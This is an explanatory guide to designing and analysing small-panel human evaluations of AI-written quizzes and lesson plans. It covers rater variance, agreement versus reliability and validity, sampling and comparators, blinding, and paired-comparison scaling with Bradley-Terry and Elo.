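# Human Evaluation of AI-Generated Learning Materials: Choosing Raters, Measuring Agreement and Drawing Conclusions from Small Panels

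## What human raters judge, and the terms the methods need

Human evaluation of AI-generated learning materials means asking teachers, subject experts or students to judge what a generative AI system has written for teaching. The panels usually have two to ten people, and much of the method consists of working out how much one can conclude from so few opinions.

Suppose three science teachers each score the same 40 quizzes from 1 to 5. One AI model wrote 20 of the quizzes and a different model wrote the other 20. Each quiz is a *material*, meaning a single item to be rated. The model that wrote it is its *source*; in other studies the source might be a teacher working with or without AI. The three teachers are the *raters*, and together they form the *panel*. Every teacher scores every quiz, which makes this a *crossed design* and yields 120 scores.

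Most studies ask raters for several scores, one for each *criterion*, because a single overall score doesn't show where the material is strong or weak. *Instructional Goal-Aligned Question Generation for Student Evaluation in Virtual Lab Settings* (2025) lists ten criteria for science questions, including fluency, factual correctness, clarity and practical use in a classroom. If a question earned 5 for fluency and 1 for correctness, the average of 3 would not show that it was well written but factually wrong. The *rubric* is the written set of criteria, with a description of what earns each score.

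Quiz questions are short and easy to rate in bulk. In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2025) had seven middle-school science teachers judge 64 multiple-choice questions. In *Assessment of Learner Engagement and Expert Evaluations*, Aydemir and Kır (2025) also gave their experts gap-fill and true-false exercises. Raters also judge longer materials, such as lesson plans and curriculum units. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two experienced tutors rated lessons with a rubric of 17 codes. Other materials are addressed to a particular student, such as feedback on an essay or a tutor's reply. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used the criteria useful, caring and human-sounding for tutoring replies, which would make little sense for a quiz.

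### Why people still do the judging

Automatic measures cost almost nothing. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs in order to follow a text. *Classroom AI* (2026) gives the formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the sentence "Plants take in carbon dioxide and give off oxygen when they make sugar" a grade level of about 6.7 (5.07 + 17.25 − 15.59), based on its 13 words and 19 syllables. Swapping "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen" makes the sentence false but leaves the grade unchanged, because the formula uses only words per sentence and syllables per word. A science teacher would catch the error at once, and could also tell whether the wrong options in a question are plausible and whether the class has covered the idea yet.

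Even as a measure of reading ease the formula does poorly. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight such formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, Flesch-Kincaid correlated 0.16 with the ratings. The best of the eight, which uses word familiarity, reached 0.37. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 although most of the formulas put it at college level or above. It contained the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which pushes the grade up, and then explained the term in plain words, which does nothing to bring the grade back down. (These were summaries for adults, so the exact figures may not carry over to school quizzes.)

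Readability formulas are still somewhat useful as a coarse screen. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, now an old model, answered "why" questions at elementary, high-school and graduate level. Raters acting as educators matched its explanations to the intended level only about half the time, compared with 79% for a smaller set that the researchers had picked from the web by hand. The readability scores of the three levels also often overlapped, so in this study the scores were consistent with the raters' judgments.

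An *AI judge*, a language model that scores materials against the rubric, is a more serious alternative to human raters. The best model that Cachola and colleagues tried reached a correlation of 0.56. But in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) filtered AI-written questions by Flesch-Kincaid score, then kept only those that three AI judges unanimously accepted for both accuracy and fit to the US science standards. A former science teacher reviewed 240 of the remaining questions and still found that the fit was imperfect, a problem the AI judges were meant to catch. She was a single reviewer and a co-author, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

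### Where the spread in scores comes from

The 120 scores in the quiz study will differ for four reasons. The study is meant to measure one of them, the difference in the *materials*. Some quizzes are better than others, and one model may write better quizzes on average.

Raters also differ in *severity*, the tendency to score consistently lower than other raters. AI judges do too. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same 12 science curriculum units from 0 to 3 on a nine-item rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.96, GPT-4o 2.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 2.18. Because the units were the same, the differences in average score come from the judges.

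Differing *tastes* are harder to deal with. In the same study, two human experts rated a lesson in which third-graders build a sculpture that balances on a point. One gave it a 3, admiring the way students predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts students to use ideas such as force, and worried that it was closer to arts and crafts. Correcting for severity would not settle this disagreement, because the two hold different views of what science teaching is. If one AI model tended to write open-ended activities and another tended to spell out the concepts, these two experts would tend to favour different models, however carefully they scored.

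The rest is *chance*, which includes tiredness, a misread line and whichever quiz happened to come just before. On six of the 64 questions in the study by Wei and colleagues, exactly one of the seven teachers chose "none of the above", and the researchers suspected a slip. The teachers were paid for half an hour, which works out at under 30 seconds to answer and judge each question.

All four causes can affect a single score. Suppose the study's average score is 3.6 and one teacher gives one quiz a 3. The quiz might be 0.4 better than average, while the teacher is 0.7 stricter than the other raters and likes this model's style 0.5 less than they do, and luck added 0.2. The score is then 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.0, which is below average even though the quiz is better than average. Nobody can recover those parts from the 3 alone, so a study needs several raters scoring several materials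 from each source to estimate them.

The usual measure of spread is the *variance*: take each score's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. Its great convenience is that, in a balanced crossed design, the variance splits into parts that add up, one for each cause. Statisticians call the parts *variance components*. Here are two teachers and five quizzes:

| | Quiz 1 | Quiz 2 | Quiz 3 | Quiz 4 | Quiz 5 | Mean |
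|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Teacher B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Quiz mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The ten scores have a variance of 1.8, which is the sum of the variance of the quiz means (0.8) and the variance of the teacher means (1.0). Taste and chance contribute nothing, because Teacher B's score is always exactly two points lower.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

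Teachers A and B never give a quiz the same score, so their *agreement* is zero. But they rank the five quizzes in the same order, and a school could use either teacher's scores to find the best ones. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, uses a pair of judges like this, one giving 3 where the other gives 1, to argue that a single figure for "interrater reliability" can mislead.

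Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) note in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that people often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. They define agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well the scores distinguish the rated items, which they express as the variance between those items divided by the total variance. For the table, that is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%.

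Whether 44% is the right figure depends on who scores what. If both teachers score every quiz, B's strictness lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect comparisons between quizzes, so for that purpose reliability is perfect. If A marks half the quizzes and B the other half, a quiz's score depends heavily on which teacher marked it, and 44% is the right figure.

Raters can also agree on most items while their scores are almost uncorrelated. If two teachers each give one of the 40 quizzes a 5 and the rest a 4, but choose different quizzes for the 5, they agree on 38 quizzes, or 95%. The correlation between their scores is −0.03, and nobody could use those scores to pick out the better quizzes. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* describes this combination as rare. It may be less rare with AI-written materials, if most of them are competent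 and raters see little difference between them.

A panel's agreement also depends on what its members are asked to judge. The seven teachers recruited by Wei and colleagues agreed more on the right answer to each question (0.70 on a scale that subtracts the agreement expected from chance) than on whether the question tested a given learning objective (0.58). Agreement can also change with the rubric. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), two instructors rated 60 AI-written questions under one version of a rubric and 60 under a revised version, and their agreement rose from 0.73 to 0.78. The revision may have helped, but each version had also guided the writing of the questions rated under it, so the instructors were rating different material the second time. A rise that small could also be due to chance.

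Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. Suppose the three teachers score a quiz about the seasons, and its answer key lists the Earth being closest to the Sun as the cause of summer. All three believe this and give the quiz 5 for accuracy. They agree perfectly but are wrong, because the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. Something similar happened when Wei and colleagues compared two language models with their teachers. The models agreed with each other more closely than the teachers did among themselves (0.89), yet on four questions both models chose the same answer and the majority of teachers chose a different one. Wei and colleagues treated the majority answer as correct, although a majority of seven can also be mistaken.

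The three teachers' ratings lack *validity* as a measure of the quiz's accuracy. The American testing standards, quoted in Shepard (2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It follows, as Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, that one validates an interpretation and never the scores themselves. The three 5s are good evidence that these teachers would accept the quiz but bad evidence that it is accurate.

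### Confidence intervals and power

Each of the 40 quizzes gets the average of its three teachers' ratings as its score. Suppose model A's 20 quizzes average 3.8 and model B's average 3.4, and that scores for quizzes from the same model typically lie about 0.8 from that model's average (a standard deviation of 0.8, the square root of the variance). The difference between the models is 0.4, but another 20 quizzes from each would have given a somewhat different figure.

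A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed a range each time, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Here the 95% interval is 0.4 ± 0.51, or roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of about 0.9 points.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If model A's quizzes really are better by 0.4, a study with 20 quizzes from each model has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching the usual 5% threshold of significance. With 64 quizzes from each model, the chance is four in five. A result of "no significant difference" from the smaller study is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

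Both calculations account for chance variation in which quizzes the models wrote, but they treat the three teachers as fixed and so ignore the chance involved in which teachers agreed to take part.

### Four claims of rising ambition

The same 120 scores can end up supporting very different sentences in a report's abstract.

| The claim is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These materials | "These 20 quizzes scored higher than those 20." | A clear rubric, competent raters, a check on their agreement |
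| The source in general | "Model A writes better science quizzes than model B." | A fair sample of what each model writes, across topics and prompts |
| Teachers in general | "Science teachers prefer model A's quizzes." | A sample of teachers large enough to show how much they differ |
| Learning | "Students learn more with model A's quizzes." | Students' results, measured after they have used the quizzes |

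This way of sorting claims comes from educational testing. *Recommendations to Support the Validity of Claims in NGSS Assessment* (Student and Gong, 2020) proposes tiers for what a state may say about a student after a science test: what the student did on the test, what the student would probably do on other questions of the same kind, and what the student can do more broadly. The tiers rest on the principle, which Kane states outright, that more ambitious claims need more support. He adds that more ambitious claims also tend to be more useful, which explains why people are tempted to make them.

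With rated materials, the middle tier has two parts, because a study generalises from its quizzes to other quizzes and from its teachers to other teachers. That may be why frameworks classify agreement between raters differently. Student and Gong list it as evidence that the scoring was sound, while *Validation of educational assessments* lists it as evidence for generalising. It is relevant to both, because when three teachers agree, they have probably read the rubric in the same way, and there is some reason to expect a fourth to agree with them.

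The 120 scores make any claim about teachers look better supported than it is, because only three teachers gave them, and scoring another hundred quizzes would not change that. Suppose all three prefer model A. If science teachers overall were evenly split, three picked at random would still all prefer A one time in eight.

A claim about learning needs data on students' results, which neither learners' opinions nor usage logs provide. In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked learners whether explanations told them something new and connected with what they already knew. Aydemir and Kır examined logs of how students interacted with the exercises. But a student can find an explanation informative, or click through every exercise, and still fail a test a week later. Students' results are also needed to determine whether raters' approval predicts learning.

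## Setting the question and sampling the materials

A panel can judge whether an AI is good only if it knows which AI, for what purpose and compared with what. Suppose a science department is considering having an AI model write its weekly quizzes. Its panel could ask, "When our teachers give this model our standard prompt, are its quizzes on the topics we teach at least as accurate and clear as the ones in our textbook?" If they are, the department will switch to the AI quizzes.

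The narrower question includes a source, a comparison, a decision and a *population of materials*, which here is every quiz the model might write on the department's topics. The panel will see only a small sample of these quizzes. The decision belongs in the question because it determines how good the quizzes need to be. A department that would accept slightly worse quizzes to save each teacher an hour a week should settle how much worse before anyone sees a score.

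Naming only the brand of a model doesn't fully identify the source of the materials, because the prompt and settings also affect what the model writes. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations* (Chaudhari, Meaney and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians rated exam questions out of 5 without knowing who wrote them. Questions that GPT-4 modelled on existing ones averaged 3.45, and questions it wrote from a detailed prompt averaged 3.23, though there were only ten of each, so the gap may be due to chance. Many researchers leave such details out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that test language models, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

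The population sampled also limits what a study can conclude. *LLM Prompt Evaluation for Educational Applications* (Holmes, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts for a reading tutor that asks follow-up questions. Of the 119 learner responses it lists, 93 came from paid crowd workers reading an economics text and only 26 from students. Most of the evidence is therefore about crowd workers, though the winning prompt may well suit students too. Chaudhari and colleagues left out topics that depend on images, such as skin conditions and heart traces, because they had too few human-written questions with images to compare. That was reasonable, but their result doesn't cover those topics.

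### Choosing the comparator

The best comparator is usually whatever the AI material would replace.

| Decision | Comparator |
|---|---|
| Replace the textbook's quizzes | The textbook's quizzes on the same topics |
| Spare teachers from writing their own | Quizzes those teachers have already used in class |
| Choose between two subscriptions | The other model, with the same prompt in the same week |
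| Let students use the quizzes unchecked | A fixed standard, such as no factual errors in 95% of quizzes |

Published material has usually been edited, but it is written for a general audience. In *Learning in Context* (2025), experts compared standard texts with AI versions tailored to a student's background and interests. They preferred the AI versions even for how natural the language was, partly because the standard academic writing seemed "dry". This is at least as much a comparison of tailored and generic writing as of AI and human writing.

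When AI materials are compared with teachers' own work, the result depends on which teachers produced it. Kessner and Kaka (2025), in *Bots and Beginners*, found that ten social studies teacher educators rated AI lesson plans above those of trainee teachers. Work by experienced teachers would be a harder comparison. So would a quiz that a teacher spent extra time on because a panel would be judging it, which is why the table specifies quizzes already used in class.

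Comparing models with each other produces a ranking, as in *StudentBench* (2026), where experts judged pairs of AI lesson plans, but the top model may still not be good enough to use. The models chosen for comparison should also be current. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) sampled thoroughly, having each model write a question for every combination of 17 topics, six levels of thinking and five prompts. But they compared the questions from eight newer small models with questions reused from an earlier study, written by models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Their finding that small models are competitive with large ones therefore applies to large models that few schools would now choose.

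AI-generated materials can be judged against a fixed standard without a comparison set, but the result can be hard to interpret. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, classified 2,230 activities from AI lesson plans and found that only 10% asked students to analyse, evaluate or create. Without lesson plans by teachers for comparison, we can't tell whether teachers do better. They cite earlier research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level.

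### Drawing the sample

The science department starts by listing every topic it teaches in each year group. Say there are 60, with 30 in biology, 18 in physics and 12 in chemistry. The panel has time to rate 20 quizzes from the model. A random draw of 20 topics from the whole list would include two or fewer chemistry topics about 15% of the time. *Stratified sampling* prevents this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing at random within each one. Here the department would draw 10 topics from biology, 6 from physics and 4 from chemistry. It could also divide the list by year group.

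If the department is particularly worried about chemistry, it can sample more chemistry topics than chemistry's share of the full list, as long as it weights each subject's average by that subject's share. The overall average is then 0.5 × the biology average + 0.3 × the physics average + 0.2 × the chemistry average.

Topics should be drawn at random because people who choose them by hand tend to pick ones they know well, or ones they expect the AI to handle well (or badly). *Innovation or Imitation?* analysed lesson plans that AI tools for teachers produced for 19 "representative" civics standards. Unless the 19 were drawn at random, readers have to trust someone's judgement that they are representative.

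Trust and colleagues avoided the problem by using all 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They also took care over the prompt. They asked ten local history teachers what they would type, and most gave one broad request. Only two said they would ask the chatbot to revise its first plan. So the researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot two short prompts for each standard, and kept the first plan that came back. They recorded the model versions and the dates of the chats, which matters most for Copilot because it had no version number. (Even so, the article dates its Gemini model to September 2024, a month after the researchers generated the plans.)

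The three chatbots produced 310 of the 318 plans requested. The missing eight were all from Gemini, which declined to help with topics such as elections. A study should count refusals like these as results, since a teacher who needs a lesson on elections gets no plan. It should count duplicates too. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts marked 14% of the AI questions as duplicates, against 7% of the human ones. Deleting the duplicates before the panel sees them would make the AI's questions look more varied than they are. Opening a new chat for each material also helps keep one output from influencing the next.

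Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, sampled much more narrowly. Five models each wrote one plan from each of three prompts, all on the electromagnetic spectrum. From these 15 plans, Liu concluded that readability depends mostly on the model, while accuracy and fit to the curriculum depend more on the prompt. But each model's result comes from three plans and each prompt's from five, so a few unusually good or bad outputs could account for either finding. One topic also can't support a conclusion about physics lessons in general. Liu calls one of the models DeepSeek V3.2 in some places and V4.2 in another, which would make the study hard to repeat.

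A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. Software scored the answers and the task was very different from lesson planning, so the percentages won't carry over, but run-to-run variation is clearly too large to ignore.

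A study has to divide its limited number of materials between topics and repeated runs. Suppose quiz scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 between topics, and of 0.5 between runs on the same topic. (Together these give roughly the 0.8 used in the earlier example.) If T is the number of topics and R the number of runs on each, the typical error of the average score is:

√(0.6² ÷ T + 0.5² ÷ (T × R))

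Twenty topics with one quiz each give an error of 0.17, while five topics with four quizzes each give 0.29 for the same amount of rating work. One quiz per topic is therefore normally the better use of raters' time. However, such a sample can't separate variation between topics from variation between runs, so it is worth generating a second quiz on a few topics to see how much the runs differ.

### Selected and edited outputs

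If 70% of a model's outputs are acceptable and someone picks the best of three, the result is acceptable 97% of the time, because the probability that all three fail is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The same selection raises a much weaker model from 40% to 78%, so it would look better than the first model if only its outputs were selected.

This calculation assumes that the person choosing can recognise an acceptable output and that the three attempts fail independently. If the model always fails on the same 30% of topics, the figure stays at 70%.

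In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write two candidate questions on each of 24 medical imaging topics and used the second when the first was unsatisfactory. On two topics both candidates failed, so the researchers prompted again. If candidates failed independently, this suggests that about 29% of the questions were unusable, since 0.29 × 0.29 is about 2 ÷ 24. If they always failed in pairs, the figure is about 8%. The 128 students and physicians saw only questions that had passed review, and the AI questions were about as difficult as the human ones. The human questions had also been reviewed and edited, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's questions a lecturer should expect to discard.

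Selection can also creep into a study that starts with a random sample. Mufti, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments*, collected 506 questions from teachers and 386 from four AI tools, and drew 50 from each set at random. Experts who didn't know the origin then rejected 3 of the teachers' questions and 7 of the AI's. The student exam used 25 survivors from each side, so its results leave out whatever difference there was in rejection rates. Fortunately, Mufti and colleagues reported the rejections. (They pooled the four tools and gave no versions, so nobody can tell which tool wrote the weak questions.)

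Selection is still appropriate when it matches how the materials will be produced in practice. If teachers will generate three quizzes and choose one, a teacher should do the same in the study, and the source being evaluated is the model plus that teacher.

The same applies to editing. Raw output shows what students would get if they used the model directly, or how much work the model leaves for a teacher, while edited output shows what a class would get from a teacher who uses AI. Because the quality of edited output partly reflects the teacher's work, a fair comparison is with what the same teacher can write without AI in the same total time, so evaluators need to record how long the editing took.

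Chaudhari and colleagues included ten GPT-4 questions that one expert had edited. These averaged 3.41, compared with 3.23 for the unedited questions and 3.46 for those by human experts. The edited and unedited sets contained different questions, so the 0.18 difference may not be due to the editing. Rating the same ten questions before and after editing would have shown its effect much more clearly.

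### Matching topics and removing clues

Some topics make for better quizzes than others, whoever writes them. If the textbook's sample happened to contain more of those topics, the textbook would have an unfair advantage. Evaluators can avoid this by taking a quiz from each source on every sampled topic and comparing the two. With the standard deviations above and 20 unmatched quizzes from each source, the difference between the sources has a margin of error of about ±0.5 points. Matching the quizzes by topic reduces this to about ±0.3 points, provided that each topic helps or hurts both sources equally.

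Linde and colleagues matched their questions closely, with eight topics in each of three specialties. A human expert wrote each question first, and the researchers then gave GPT-4o that question's learning objective. This made the pairs very comparable, but it also meant that GPT-4o did not have to select what was worth asking. To include that selection in the comparison, a study should give both sources only the topic.

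Hiding the source from raters works only if the material doesn't give it away. Each chatbot that Trust and colleagues tested used much the same layout whatever the topic. ChatGPT's plans ended with homework, for example, while Copilot's had a class discussion after the last activity. A rater could probably learn to tell them apart after reading a few. Length and stock phrases are also clues. Linde and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep answer options similar in length and to avoid words such as "always" and "none". Their participants guessed a question's origin correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance.

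As in that study, the best time to remove clues is before the writing starts. The department can give every source the same template, number of questions and word limit. If one source is an existing textbook, the model should follow the textbook's format. Afterwards, someone outside the panel can paste everything into one layout and delete remarks like "Here is your quiz!" That person shouldn't shorten or reword anything else, because the panel would then be rating the edits.

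Uniform formatting can make material less useful, because layout affects how easy it is to use. A lesson plan with its timings in a table is easier to follow in front of 30 children than the same plan in paragraphs. Uniform headings can also change the content. Several of Gemini's plans had a section on adapting the lesson for different students, and putting all the plans under the same headings would mean deleting that section or inventing one for the others. One compromise is to have the panel rate accuracy and clarity on the uniform versions, then rate ease of use on the originals in a separate round, although some raters will recognise the source.

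### When the model is replaced

Vendors replace models faster than researchers publish. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would not solve this, because the successor was already out when journals received 81% of the late articles with usable dates. More rigorous designs can lengthen the lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against 3 months for the median preprint. A small panel has an advantage here if it can finish in a few weeks.

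*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating historical measurements from claims about the present. "Model A's quizzes averaged 3.8 in April 2026" remains true after a new model is released, but "AI quizzes average 3.8" may be out of date within months. Unfavourable findings probably go out of date fastest, because newer models are usually better. A finding that the quizzes are good enough is more likely to hold for a new version, but that version may write in a different style or refuse different topics, so the department should still check.

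Checking a new model takes little work if the department has kept its topic list, prompt, textbook quizzes and every output. It can have the new model write quizzes on the same 20 topics and mix in some of the old ones to see whether the raters have become stricter since the first round. The department has to save the old quizzes when they are generated, because once a vendor retires a model, outsiders may not be able to run it again.

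## Choosing between scores, rankings and paired comparisons

Once the science department has its quizzes, it must decide what its raters will record about each one. That choice determines which questions the department can answer from the results.

| Question | Response format | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer key correct? | Yes-or-no check | The percentage of quizzes that pass |
| How clear is the wording? | Graded score, such as 1 to 5 | An average for each criterion |
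| What needs fixing? | Marking of specific errors | A list of faults and a count |
| Which of these three is best? | Ranking | An order |
| Which source do teachers prefer, and how often? | Paired comparison | A win rate for each pair of sources |
| Could a teacher use it tomorrow? | Use, revise or discard | The share of quizzes in each group |

Yes-or-no checks suit requirements that materials must meet regardless of their other strengths. In *New Curriculum, New Chance* (2024), an AI system wrote lesson plans for Ugandan secondary schools, and one history plan covered the wrong topic. The plan still showed good teaching approaches, so its score was open to interpretation. A separate check, "Is this plan on the assigned topic?", would have failed it.

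Graded scores can cover many criteria. Meixner, Tristram and colleagues (2026) had teaching experts score AI lesson plans for the basketball layup on 28 criteria, each from 1 to 5. This gives a detailed profile, but it takes raters a lot of work, and testing so many criteria requires a statistical correction. Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one gives a 4 where another would give a 3.

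Marking errors is slower still, but a second expert can check every entry. The errors are hard to add up, because a wrong answer key matters more than a typo. One solution is to fix the deductions in advance. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), on a contest for AI systems that make teaching videos, lists a deduction of 0.3 for one slide that feels cheap or uncanny, 0.6 for two and 1.0 for three or more.

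Asking raters whether to use, revise or discard a draft is closest to the decision a teacher makes about it. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR-AIG*, built a review tool for AI-written test questions around this decision. An expert in critical thinking used it to review 24 questions and judged 7 ready to use with few or no edits, wanted revisions to 15 and discarded 2.

The expert also rated the parts of each question separately, which helped locate the faults. In the six fill-in-the-blank items, the expert accepted the wording of every question but rejected four reading passages. None of the six items got the lowest overall rating, presumably because someone could replace the passage. Written comments such as "Answer appears verbatim in the passage" recorded what to fix.

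Only one expert sorted the questions, so we can't know whether another would have sorted them the same way. Four OpenAI models, all now old, used the same scale and gave no item the lowest overall rating. The tool also labels its middle option "neutral", but "revise" would be clearer because the option is for questions that need work. That label would still cover everything from moving a comma to rewriting the passage, so it is worth asking raters to estimate how many minutes the revision would take.

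### From paired comparisons to a scale

Ranking works well for a few items. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, suggest it for five or fewer. With more items, raters find it easier to compare two at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model can combine their choices.

Suppose the department is choosing between model A, model B and its textbook. Each source supplies one quiz on each of the 20 topics, and three teachers compare every pair of quizzes on the same topic. That makes 60 comparisons between any two sources:

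| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Model A and model B | A wins 40, B wins 20 |
| Model B and the textbook | B wins 40, the textbook wins 20 |
| Model A and the textbook | A wins 48, the textbook wins 12 |

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each source a single number, its strength. If two sources have strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is a ÷ (a + b). Strengths of 4 for model A, 2 for model B and 1 for the textbook fit these results exactly. Model A should beat model B in 4 ÷ 6 of comparisons, or 40 in 60, and the textbook in 4 ÷ 5, or 48 in 60. Model B should beat the textbook in 2 ÷ 3, or 40 in 60.

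Software finds the strengths by repeated correction. It can start by giving every source a strength of 1. To update a source, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the pair's combined strength and adds up the results. It then divides the source's total wins by that sum to get the new strength. Model A has 88 wins, so its new strength is 88 ÷ (60 ÷ 2 + 60 ÷ 2), or 1.47. Model B gets 1.00 and the textbook 0.53. A second round gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, and the numbers eventually settle in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

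Real results rarely fit this well. If model A had beaten the textbook in only 30 of the 60 comparisons, no set of strengths could match all three results, because a source that usually beats model B should beat the textbook even more often. A large mismatch may mean the teachers looked for different things in different pairs.

When the model does fit, it can predict the result of a pairing that nobody judged. Odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, and 2 to 1 for B over the textbook, imply 4 to 1 for A over the textbook. Large studies can therefore skip some pairs. The Teaching Monster contest had ten systems, and 59 crowd raters made 246 comparisons covering 43 of the 45 possible pairs. The contest scored the systems with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same formula on a different scale. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Each system started at 1500, and when two systems with equal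 scores were compared, the winner gained 16 points. Because Elo updates the scores after every comparison, the final scores depend partly on the order of the comparisons.

*StudentBench* fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 2,028 reviews by 51 expert tutors. The tutors saw two AI lesson plans for the same student, without the models' names, and said on each of eight criteria which was better and whether the preference was slight or strong. A strong preference counted double, so tutors who often reported strong preferences had more influence than those who rarely did.

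The tutors could also call a tie, but the researchers left ties out of the model. Ties made up about 4% of the judgments on how a plan divided the study time but 18% of those on whether its examples and answer keys were correct. Someone choosing between two AI tutors would want to know if they were equally accurate, so a study that leaves ties out of its model should still report how many there were.

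### Why the winner may not be good enough

The strengths 4, 2 and 1 don't show whether any of the quizzes are fit to use. Only their ratios matter, so 400, 200 and 100 would predict the same results. If every quiz had a wrong answer in its key, the three teachers could still have made the same 180 choices.

Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024), in *Howzat?*, had Java teachers compare hints written by AI models and by experienced teachers for students who were stuck on a program. The comparisons couldn't show whether all the hints were good or all were bad, so the researchers also asked how the hints compared with giving no hint at all. The teachers generally thought that most of the hints would help.

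Another solution is to mix in material of a known standard. Jones and Davies describe a study that put official grade-boundary scripts among the students' work. Before the comparisons start, the department could likewise agree on a set of quizzes that are only just acceptable. If this borderline set has a strength of 3, model A's quizzes beat it 57% of the time (4 ÷ 7) and model B's only 40% (2 ÷ 5). If its strength is 0.5, all three sources usually beat it. The department might decide differently in these two cases, even though the three sources rank in the same order.

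A quiz that raters prefer overall to a borderline one may still have errors in its answer key. To make its decision, the department needs a yes-or-no check on accuracy as well as the comparison with the textbook.

### Comparative judgement and teaching materials

Schools already rank students' work through repeated paired comparisons, a method called *comparative judgement*. No More Marking, a company that runs a platform for it, reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing this way since 2017.

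The main advantage of paired comparisons is that a rater's severity doesn't affect the result, because a strict teacher who has to choose between two quizzes can't mark both down. Differences in taste still affect it. If half the teachers always prefer model A's quizzes and half always prefer model B's, the two models get equal estimated strengths, although no teacher thinks they are equally good.

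The method also needs a lot of comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of judgments and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. At that rate, producing a score for each of 40 quizzes would take 400 comparisons, whereas three teachers grading every quiz would give 120 scores. The department can use fewer comparisons because it wants to compare sources and doesn't need a precise score for each quiz.

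Small panels are also risky in comparative judgement. The usual reliability figure compares the spread of the items' scores with the estimated error in those scores. A more direct test is to split the judges into two random groups, score the items separately from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. In one study that Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed, with nine novice judges, the usual figure was 0.76, above the conventional target of 0.7, but the correlation between the two halves of the panel was only 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.8 on the usual figure and cite earlier advice to use at least ten judges.

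They also confirm that the usual figure comes out too high when software chooses each pair based on earlier results, a method known as adaptive pairing. Brown and colleagues used this method in their study of programming hints, the closest test of comparative judgement on AI-written teaching material. Eight to ten teachers ranked 25 hints for each of four pieces of student code. The four reliabilities were 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60, all below 0.8 even though adaptive pairing inflates them. The positions of individual hints are therefore rather uncertain. Averages over many hints are steadier, and GPT-4's hints ranked highest on average, ahead of the human ones.

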